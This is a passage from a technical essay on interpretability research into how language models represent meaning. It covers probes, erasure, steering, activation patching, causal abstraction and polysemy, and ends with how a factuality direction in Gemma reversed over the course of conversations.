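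A probe's score gives a minimum for the amount of information in the vectors. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, it takes one bit of information to know which kind a word is. Suppose the probe's average loss on new examples, which measures the uncertainty and error in its predictions, is 0.2 bits. The vectors then carry at least 0.8 bits of that information. Another probe might do better, so the vectors may carry more, and a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

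A probe's success can also mislead, because activation vectors preserve nearly everything about the text, and a flexible enough probe could learn to work out parts of speech for itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a safeguard in 2019, called the control task. Researchers give each word a random label and keep it the same everywhere, so that "table" might always count as a verb and "run" as a noun. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If a probe scored 97 percent on the real labels and 95 percent on the random ones, we would learn little about the model from its success. A simpler probe that scored 94 percent on the real labels and 55 percent on the random ones would be better evidence.

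Even with good controls, researchers can misdescribe what a probe detects. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss probes that separate true statements from false ones. Most true statements in a dataset are also believed by experts, so such a probe may be tracking expert opinion instead of truth. One probe of this kind, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. The choice of labels also matters. Researchers probing a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello got very different results when they labelled the squares by colour than when they labelled them by whose turn it was.

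A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not any system uses it. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, and the later layers multiply the first by zero. A probe could read a property off the first number perfectly, yet that number would have no effect on what the model wrote.

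### Erasing, steering and correcting

To test whether a model uses a property encoded in its vectors, researchers change the vectors and observe the output. One method, iterative null space projection, erases the property. Researchers train a linear probe to detect it, subtract each vector's component along the probe's direction, and train another probe on what remains, repeating until no linear probe can detect the property. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

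The kind of error a model makes after erasure matters as much as the number of errors. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If erasure changes this to 50 percent each, the model has lost the distinction between singular and plural, as the researchers intended. If erasure changes it to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were", the model still distinguishes singular from plural, and the researchers have damaged something else.

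Erasure often causes other damage, because directions overlap. In the earlier example, the directions for cat, tax and violin were 120 degrees apart. Erasing the cat direction, (1, 0), from the tax vector, (−0.5, 0.87), leaves (0, 0.87), and the reading for tax falls from 1 to 0.75. If the model then did worse on questions about tax, we might wrongly conclude that the cat direction also represents tax. Researchers can check for this by probing for other properties before and after erasure, and by erasing random directions for comparison.

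Erasure can also remove too little. "Null It Out", the paper that introduced iterative null space projection, found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so later layers might recover it too. Parts of the model that are normally inactive may take over when researchers disable another part. So even if an erasure has no effect, the model may have been using the information.

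Steering adds a direction instead of removing it, as in the experiment that made Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. The change in output shows that later layers respond to the direction. But strong steering can give a vector values that it never has on ordinary text, and the model's response to those values may be poor evidence of what the direction normally does.

To test for misrepresentation in the waltz example, researchers would correct the vector for "waltzes" by adjusting it until probes classified it as a noun, while keeping the probe readings for other properties roughly the same. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original mistake probably came from misrepresenting the word. Millière and Buckner add that such a test needs a theory of content to supply the standard of correctness. The experiment can show that an internal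 state caused the wrong answer, but a theory has to establish that the state was supposed to track parts of speech.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third criterion and objects that the criteria apply to only one task at a time, which makes claims about representation less general. The second objection matters for one-to-one meaning because a direction could meet all three criteria for grammatical number when a model chooses verbs, and for something unrelated when it translates. A test of one-to-one meaning has to cover several tasks.

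### One patching experiment

Patching copies part of a model's internal state from one text into another. Unlike steering, it uses values that the model itself has computed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with two landmarks. We can carry out their example on the vector at the last token of the landmark's name, in one of the middle layers:

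1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the vector.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second text again, but replace the vector at the end of "Colosseum" with the saved one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the vector matters for recalling where a landmark is. If it still answers "Rome", either the vector lacks that information or the model also has it elsewhere. An answer that fits neither landmark would suggest that the patch disrupted the model's processing.

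"Paris" would still leave it open whether the vector carries the word "Paris", the city or the tower. To find out, we could patch the same vector into other sentences about the Colosseum:

| Text that receives the vector | Without the patch | If it carries only the word "Paris" | If it carries the city | If it carries the tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | Rome | Paris | Paris | Paris |
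| "The main language spoken around the Colosseum is" | Italian | Italian, or "Paris" by mistake | French | French |
| "The Colosseum opened in the year" | 80 | 80, or "Paris" by mistake | 80 | 1889 |

The second and third sentences can distinguish the three contents, provided the model knows the answers. The first can't, although it is the obvious one to test.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit had changed more than one answer. But Makelov and colleagues cite later studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it.

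Harding points out that patching assumes the two texts differ only in the property under test, which is hard to arrange outside simple examples, and that the model represented the first text correctly. The second assumption makes patching poorly suited to testing for misrepresentation, because the vector that researchers copy in as the right answer may itself be wrong.

### Searching for a variable

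Replacing a whole vector changes everything it carries. Researchers can instead patch along a single direction, **v**, of length 1. If **a** and **b** are the vectors for the two texts, and p and q are their dot products with **v**, the patched vector is

**b** + (p − q)**v**

This gives the second text the first text's reading along **v** and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged.

Causal abstraction is a theory of what such an experiment should show. Researchers write down a simple algorithm for a task and look for parts of the network that match its variables, in the sense that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each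 pair matches and then compares the two results.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds; a smile and a frown | Same | Different | No |
| A diamond and a square; two smiles | Different | Same | No |
| First input, with the first-pair result copied from the second | Different | Different | Yes |

The prediction in the last row is demanding because both inputs get the answer no, but copying one internal variable between them should produce a yes. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of a layer's vectors and tests whether swapping certain rotated coordinates has the predicted effects. Its score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

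Researchers couldn't find the algorithm's variables in any group of individual units in a network that had learned this task, but they found them after rotating its activation space. This supports the idea that vehicles can be directions or small groups of directions. It is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the experiment tests a whole pattern of effects.

### Directions that only seem to matter

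A search for directions that change the output can find one the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer computes (1, 0) for a text about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for one about the Colosseum. The first number has no effect on later layers. A positive second number would make the model answer "Paris", but the second number is zero for both texts, so the layer contributes nothing to the answer, which the model computes elsewhere.

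The next patch is from the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The Eiffel Tower's reading is 0.71 and the Colosseum's is −0.71, so the patch adds about 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1). The result is (0, 1). The second number has become positive, and the model answers "Paris".

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The texts differ along one half of the direction, but that half has no effect on the output. The other half can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it normally has the same value for both texts. Patching along either half alone would not change the output in this example. Patching along both together makes it look as though the layer stores the landmark's location.

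They found such a direction in a language model completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The direction seemed to carry information about the names' positions, although earlier research had found that its layer contributed almost nothing to the answer. They found the same effect in factual recall, which could explain why editing a fact sometimes works even in a layer that doesn't store it.

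Another interpretation is that the model does store the information there, in two directions whose effects cancel out. In the example, these would be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the patch would change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because such pairs should exist in almost every layer of a certain type between two communicating parts of a model. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests their case.

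They still think patching along directions can be useful. For the same task, they found a direction whose role they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism. They also consider it safer to patch the running vector that the layers keep adding to than to patch inside a layer. A change in the output isn't enough to identify a vehicle with one-to-one meaning. Researchers also need to check that the direction normally varies with the property, and that later layers use the part that varies.

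### When every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if researchers allow any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
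- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The map can succeed by computing the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network computed none of them. Because every input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the vector, calculate the variables and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the coordinates back into a vector that makes the network give the required answer.

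Experiments showed this can happen even when the last assumption is false. Sutter and colleagues tested small research models called Pythia on the task of deciding who received something. With a flexible map, 100 percent of swaps agreed with the algorithm in models whose weights were still random. The map also worked for the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only after training was complete.

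For the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps agreed with the algorithm on more than 80 percent of swaps in a random network. Linear maps had worked worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables, but flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers. Agreement with one algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, so a matching map can be hard to find even when the theorem guarantees it exists.

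A related problem is that many algorithms can match the same network, as Maxime Méloux and others found in work cited by Sutter and colleagues. Geiger and colleagues give a simple example in which a circuit takes two pairs of objects. It first computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no separate step for whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this from the other two results, because the second pair matches exactly when they are both yes or both no.

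The circuit has a vehicle for "the second pair matches" only if we allow this translation. To change the recovered variable for the first pair while keeping the second fixed, an experimenter would have to set the first result and also rewrite the rule for the final answer. Whether a code is one-to-one can therefore depend on which translations and interventions we allow.

### Restricting the maps and testing new cases

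One response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues find this reasonable because later parts of a network can easily read linearly available information. They also know of no study showing that a variable of this kind has a non-linear vehicle in a pretrained large language model, though some variables need more than one dimension.

Allowing only linear maps could still miss real vehicles. In a 2024 study, small networks that learned to repeat sequences used "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction stood for a symbol and its size stood for the symbol's position in the sequence. Copies of one symbol at different positions lay along the same line, so no fixed set of directions separated them. The restriction also favours the view that features are directions, because a search limited to linear maps can't find evidence for any alternative. Sutter and colleagues find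 linear maps intuitively more convincing, but say they can't formally justify preferring them.

Testing new cases is a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but scored low on names that weren't in their training data, so they had not found a general variable for who received something. The result of such a test therefore depends on how much the new cases differ from the training data.

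Geiger and colleagues accept that every network may implement every suitable algorithm in a weak sense, but deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do next. If a system compares shapes and faces using a general variable for sameness, it should be able to use the same variable to compare arrows pointing up and down. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

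Predicting new cases also helps us identify misrepresentation. Suppose that a network treats one pair of different objects as the same. The algorithm that fits the network perfectly includes this exception, so by that standard the network made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. We could justify that preference by the simpler algorithm's success in predicting new cases, but not by its fit to the old ones.

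### Why behaviour still matters

Some questions about content also need evidence from a model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas what people accept can depend on what is at stake. Both can guide what a system does, and both can be internally consistent, so a probe trained on one set of statements could detect either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe whether the model's answers change.

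Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think behavioural tests show that language models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences. But they put more weight on internal evidence from probes and interventions, because it begins to explain why a model produces its output. Behaviour alone is not enough to show how a network reaches its answers. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It could be relying on the shape of the ears or of the pupils, and if the two always went together, its answers would be the same either way.

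These positions are compatible. A picture of a cat with floppy ears would show which of the two rules the network uses, but not which part of the network applies it. An intervention could identify that part, but only new pictures could show whether "ears" or "pupils" is the right label for it. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about mechanisms in general, and recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure as well as success rates. But Harding thinks that if two properties always occur together in the training data, and researchers can't change the reading for one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents.

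### A fair test of one-to-one content

A fair test must be one that a model could fail. To test the claim that a certain direction stands for financial banks and nothing else, researchers would use one set of texts to choose the layer, the direction, the kinds of map they will allow, and the smallest effect that counts. They would also list rival labels, such as the word "bank", money in general, and financial words that are about to appear. Adding Quine's kind of rival, "attached parts of a bank", would not help, because it fits every text as well as "financial banks" does.

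Researchers would then use different kinds of text for which the rival views predict different results, such as stories about river banks, articles about tax, and reports that call a bank a lender. Patching along the direction should change the model's answers about whether something is a financial bank, by about the same amount in each kind of text. It should not change answers about rivers or tax that have nothing to do with banks. The readings should stay within their normal range, and the effect should appear in several tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries.

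The same procedure should fail with random directions and in a model with random weights. If it succeeds there, the success comes from the method rather than from anything the model has learned. A direction from a sparse autoencoder should also appear in a second dictionary from a separate training run, because two runs often find different latents.

Passing these tests would support the claim that the vehicle has one content. To test whether the content has only one vehicle, researchers would erase the direction. If the model could still distinguish banks from other businesses in some texts, they would search those texts for another direction and patch along it. If the patch worked and the new direction carried the same content, the content would have more than one vehicle. If they found no such direction, the one-vehicle claim would not be refuted for the texts, tasks and kinds of vehicle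 they searched, but a second vehicle could exist elsewhere.

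## Does a word or a direction keep one meaning across contexts?

Researchers rarely run a test that thorough, but they have run parts of it on neurons, stored embeddings, activation vectors and directions. Any of these could keep the same meaning from text to text.

### Neurons

A transformer's neurons are the numbers in the longer vector that each layer computes after attention. Most of them respond to things that seem unrelated, and the usual explanation is superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for some cases: a neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside may just be responding to the word "bank".

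One study measured how similar a model's neuron activity was between paired sentences, using 407 ambiguous words from texts in which people had marked each word's sense. In Llama 2 70B, the largest of the nine models tested, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 when the sentences used the same word with different meanings and 0.076 when they used different words with the same meaning. Similarity was also higher for the same word in the other eight models. So a neuron that seems to mix two concepts may represent only the word they share.

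Fewer than 1 percent of neurons clearly separated a word's senses, but when Ait Hou and Hwa held the neurons for one sense at their average values, GPT-2 became worse at predicting sentences with that sense and hardly changed on sentences with the other. Models could still represent senses well across many neurons, because the standard for a single neuron was strict: its average activity had to differ between the senses by more than two standard deviations. If the difference were only 0.4 standard deviations in each of a hundred neurons that varied independently, no neuron would pass, but the senses would be 4 standard deviations apart along a direction that combines all of them.

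Sparse autoencoders are used to find such directions, but many of their latents also fail to separate a word's senses. Among the latents active on ambiguous words in two small models, 18 to 36 percent responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One latent was active on 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and on almost half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa think it encodes word form, but a latent that responds to so many words can't identify any one of them.

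### Stored embeddings

A token's embedding is the same in every text, so an ambiguous word has one embedding for all its senses. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "rock" include "stone", "metal", "pop", "punk" and "boulder" (Grindrod 2026, *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*), so its vector lies somewhere between geology and music. If geology had the direction (1, 0) and music (0, 1), an embedding of (1, 1) would be equally close to both. In a text about cliffs, later layers could add (1, −1) to get (2, 0), which points in the geology direction. The initial embedding of "rock" has a single content only if we take that content to be the word itself.

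Some philosophers think words have no stored meaning, and that people work out each use from general knowledge and memories of earlier uses. A language model would fit this view if its embeddings were placeholders and all meaning came from later layers. Grindrod and Grindrod regard the clusters of related words they found as evidence against this. They also found that the clusters reflect people's ratings of words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness.

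### Words in several pieces

A word that the tokeniser splits has no embedding of its own, and its pieces often have nothing to do with its meaning. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from an activation vector. At the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within a few layers, both for the earlier tokens and for the last token itself. This didn't happen at other tokens.

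Feucht and colleagues think the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. The probes' failure is only indirect evidence of this, since the information might remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect. When the researchers used the effect to list Llama 2's hidden vocabulary, 45 percent of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles were split words or names, but they recovered less than 2 percent of the split words in those texts.

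In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly by taking the vector at the last piece of a split word and inserting it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the whole word 64 percent of the time, though it had never received such a vector as input. One vector can therefore stand in for a whole word, much as an embedding does. But for 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector got the model to write the whole word.

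The model has to build this vector from the pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* cites, as an early clue, neurons that responded to "Libertarian" in a model whose tokeniser had split the word into "Libert" and "arian". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole. Near the end of the network, they then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the split and whole versions.

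"Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48. The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the first. In pairs like this, copying the output of second-layer attention from the first word into the second closed an average of 53 percent of the gap between them. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying attention's output had almost no effect, but copying the output of the non-linear step after it also closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the next step combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested.

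How well this works depends on where the word is cut. After "ad-vanced", the model predicted nearly the same continuations as after the whole word, including "technology". After "advance-d", it predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft". The same word in the same place can therefore lead to different internal states, which counts against the idea that each content has only one vehicle. The method can't be used on words like "northeastern", which have no whole-token version to compare with. A split word with a low score might also have a usable representation that differs from the whole word's.

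### How much do a word's activation vectors vary?

Early measurements suggested that very little of a word's activation vector stays constant across contexts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's vectors. The paper infers that the models don't simply pick from a short list of senses, since a fixed vector would then explain much more.

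This is good evidence that context changes the vectors, but not that it changes the word's meaning, since the vectors also encode much besides the word. We also usually measure variance around the average vector, so a component that never changes adds nothing to the variance, and a word with such a component could still score close to zero.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They compared the vectors for the same word in two sentences, such as "cloud" in a sentence about rain and in one about storing photos. The two vectors were furthest apart by cosine similarity in the middle layers and then moved closer together. But the predictions the model would make from them differed most in the final layers.

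Both can happen at once because cosine similarity measures only the angle between vectors. Suppose the two vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a middle layer, and (10, 1.5) and (10, −1.5) in a late one. Their similarity rises from 0 to 0.96, although the difference in the second number grows from 2 to 3. If the model's predictions depend on the second number, the predictions from the two vectors will differ more in the late layer. A list of nearest neighbours from that layer could therefore hide a difference in sense that the model uses.

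Some of Scott and colleagues' sentences can't test this, however. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after "bank", and these models compute a word's vector only from that word and earlier ones. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", so the vectors for "bank" must be identical too. The finding depends on pairs like "the dark cloud" and "the data cloud", where the clue comes first. Copying vectors from late layers between sentences also changed the predictions. This is to be expected because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector.

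Grindrod draws a theory of meaning from the way transformers process words. He applies it to polysemy, where one word has several related senses, as "book" can mean a physical object or the story in it. On one existing theory, such a word has a core meaning that context adjusts. On another, its meanings fill a region of a continuous space, and none of them is the core. Grindrod thinks transformers combine the two, because the embedding serves as a core and attention changes it into any of countless points in a region. He cites a 2020 study of BERT in which the vectors for two senses of a word tended to be closer together when people judged the senses to be more related.

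This account resembles Smolensky's family of patterns for coffee, but with a fixed starting point. It also places transformers between two positions in the philosophy of language. Semantic minimalists think words have standing meanings that can be part of what a sentence literally says, while radical contextualists think a standing meaning is never enough by itself. A transformer's embedding could serve as a complete meaning because it is the same kind of vector as the result, but in practice attention always modifies it.

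Grindrod acknowledges the odd consequence that transformers treat "rock", whose two senses he regards as unrelated, in the same way as "book". Another difficulty is that a vector can change without the meaning changing. In one of his own examples, the vectors for "Birds fly" differ depending on whether "London is the capital of England" comes before it, yet the sentence means the same. To know whether context changed the meaning of "birds", we have to find out which differences between the vectors affect what the model does with the word.

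### Do relations stay constant when vectors move?

A word's vector may be able to change while its meaning stays the same, as long as other words' vectors change with it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) make a similar claim in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They studied 23 models trained only to predict text, from six families and with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. A word's shift is its vector in one of these five prompts minus its vector in the neutral prompt.

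No single direction explained most of the variation in the shifts. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give figures, the direction with the most variance accounted for 7 to 15 percent of the total. They conclude that context moves each concept in its own way, and that steering a model with one vector leaves out part of context's effect.

But this measure only covers differences from the average shift, so it leaves out any movement that every word shared. Another of their measures implies a large shared movement. A typical word's shift was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees from it. One direction therefore explains a good part of most shifts, and only the rest lacks a dominant direction.

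The remaining differences were related to properties of the words. More concrete words, such as "carpet" compared with "belief", had shifts closer to the average direction (the rank correlations between concreteness and distance from the average ranged from −0.21 to −0.41). Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract words move more variably because they are less grounded in perception. The correlations are modest, and they compare different words in the same prompt, so they don't measure how much one word's direction changes from prompt to prompt. Words with many close neighbours in an older set of word vectors also moved less.

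The shifts were similar across models. For example, Hu and colleagues predicted how a prompt would move "dog" in Llama 3.1 by averaging the movements of other words in Llama, giving the most weight to words that moved like "dog" in Qwen2.5. These predictions were clearly better than ones with shuffled weights, which were close to useless. The arrangement of the words within each prompt was also similar, scoring above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most pairs of models. Scrambling the contexts lowered the scores considerably, so the similarity doesn't come only from the words themselves.

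From this, Hu and colleagues propose that concepts are stable because their relations to one another remain consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. Their experiments support flexibility better than stability, because they compared relations between words across models given the same prompt, not across prompts within one model. Two models could both place "dog" nearest to "wolf" when the prompt is about categories and nearest to "teddy bear" when it is about feelings. The models would agree with each other under each prompt, even though the word nearest to "dog" changed between prompts. Researchers could test for stability by comparing how the words are arranged under two prompts within one model.

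Constant relations would still not guarantee constant meaning. Suppose true statements have the value 1 along some direction and false ones −1, and a change of context reverses every sign. All the distances between statements stay the same, but a later layer that treats positive values as true would misclassify every statement. A word's neighbours can also change when its meaning doesn't. Hu and colleagues use six prompts to ask for different information about the same animal. "Dog" presumably means the same in all six, so a change in its neighbours might reflect the question rather than a change in the word's meaning.

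### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such a reversal in Google's Gemma 3 27B, though only for some statements. They first gave the model general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the answers to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, keeping 10 percent of the questions for testing.

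If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one, the margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ (φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻))

A question whose correct answer scores 2 and incorrect answer scores −3 contributes 5 to the total, or −5 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the probe tends to classify incorrect answers as the factual ones.

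In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the reverse of the truth. After two examples, the margin for new science questions became negative, as did the margin along an "ethics" direction found in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had detected something like the answer the situation called for, so they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to pick out the factual answer in both.

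Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are centres of energy in some religious traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't taken part in either, but the researchers presented the model's lines as its own. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation and still positive for general facts. The model's answers followed a similar pattern:

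| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | On opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The direction also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When the researchers had it play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had a much weaker effect. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers, partly restored the margin. A 12-billion-parameter version of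 Gemma behaved similarly, but a 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. The results on chakras are also easier to interpret than those on consciousness, where some people would dispute which answers are correct.

### Steering in different contexts

Lampinen and colleagues used steering to test whether a direction affects the model in the same way before and after a conversation, which a probe can't show. They steered with a different direction, fitted at the position just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was yes. With no earlier conversation, pushing Gemma along this direction made it more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. For the questions about consciousness, the effect was similar in both contexts.

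One fixed response could produce both results from different starting points, so they don't show that the direction came to mean the opposite. Suppose later layers make "yes" most likely when the reading along the direction is 2, and less likely on either side of that. Adding 2 to a reading of 0 then makes "yes" more likely, while adding 2 to a reading of 2 makes it less likely.

The effect of steering can also vary a lot between questions in the same set. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average difference between activation vectors for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. For many behaviours, steering worked on average but had no effect, or the reverse effect, on some questions. Steering was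 more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents some of these behaviours.

He also made steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Each behaviour might have several vehicles, or the vectors might share a part that produces the whole effect. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are 60 degrees apart, but they have the same effect if later layers use only the first number. Researchers could test for this by removing the shared part and steering with what remains.

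### What did the factuality direction mean?

Gemma's factuality direction might have changed its meaning during the chakras conversation, so that a high reading no longer indicated truth for questions about chakras. Or the direction might have kept its meaning while the model came to represent false claims about chakras as true. It might also have always represented something that usually goes with factuality, such as the beliefs of the speaker the model is playing, rather than factuality itself.

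Only a change in the direction's meaning would count against the idea that it has one content. If the model's stance changed instead, the direction misrepresented some claims but kept the same content. If the direction never meant factuality, its content was still constant, and the researchers mislabeled it.

The results on general facts are evidence against a change of meaning, because the direction would have to stand for truth in questions about sound and for something else in questions about chakras in the same conversation. In the argument between two speakers, the margin switched whenever the speaker did, which makes a lasting change of stance unlikely. Lampinen and colleagues also think the model is playing a role and that its beliefs haven't changed.

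"What the speaker takes to be true" also fits the other findings. A person playing the opposite-day game gives false answers without believing them, which would explain how a probe could find a direction that ignored the game. Someone can also write a story about a civilisation inside the sun without believing in it, and stories had little effect. This makes the third explanation the most plausible, but so far the evidence for it comes only from probes.

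An experiment could separate the three by distinguishing what is true from what a speaker believes. After the chakras conversation, researchers would add a claim such as "Opening the heart chakra cures diabetes", attributed either to the same character or to a medical examiner. They would take the reading at the end of the claim and then ask the model what follows from it, such as whether a patient still needs insulin. Then they would set the reading for new claims to the same low or high value before and after the conversation, and compare how the model's later answers changed. Using the same values would keep different starting points from affecting the comparison.

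| | The direction changed its meaning | The model's stance changed | It means what the speaker takes to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for the false claim when the examiner is the speaker | Stays high | Stays high | Becomes low |
| Effect of a high reading on later answers | Differs before and after the conversation | The model relies on the claim, whoever the speaker is | The model relies on the claim only when answering as that speaker |

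Researchers should also look for another direction that separates true claims from false ones whoever is speaking. They would fit it on some conversations and test it on others with different topics and roles. If changing the model's activation along that direction changed what the model treated as fact for every speaker, it would be a better candidate for a representation of factuality than the direction that reversed.

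## Do different words, languages and models share one representation of the same thing?

Even if a direction keeps one meaning in every text, other directions could have the same meaning. To look for duplicates, researchers give a model the same content in different forms and check whether the same internal items respond. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was an early sign that one item can represent the same content in many forms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that it was active for the bridge in several languages, in images and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Other researchers later found a latent for eyes that was active on the colon in ":)" and on lines of code that draw eyes.

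Beckmann and Queloz describe the bridge latent as both sensitive, because it responds to the bridge in many forms, and specific, because it reaches its highest activation only for that bridge. Neither property shows that this latent is the model's only representation of the bridge.

### One concept in several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The team used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find the active latents, then drew a graph of how they affected each other and the answer. In all three languages, latents for smallness and for opposites led to latents for largeness. Separate latents tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word the model wrote.

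Of the 27 latents that the team classed as multilingual in these graphs, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to stay in the simplified graph for all three. The model seems to represent the question similarly each time but rely on somewhat different latents to answer it. These figures don't measure how much of the model's processing is shared, because they leave out every latent that the team didn't class as multilingual.

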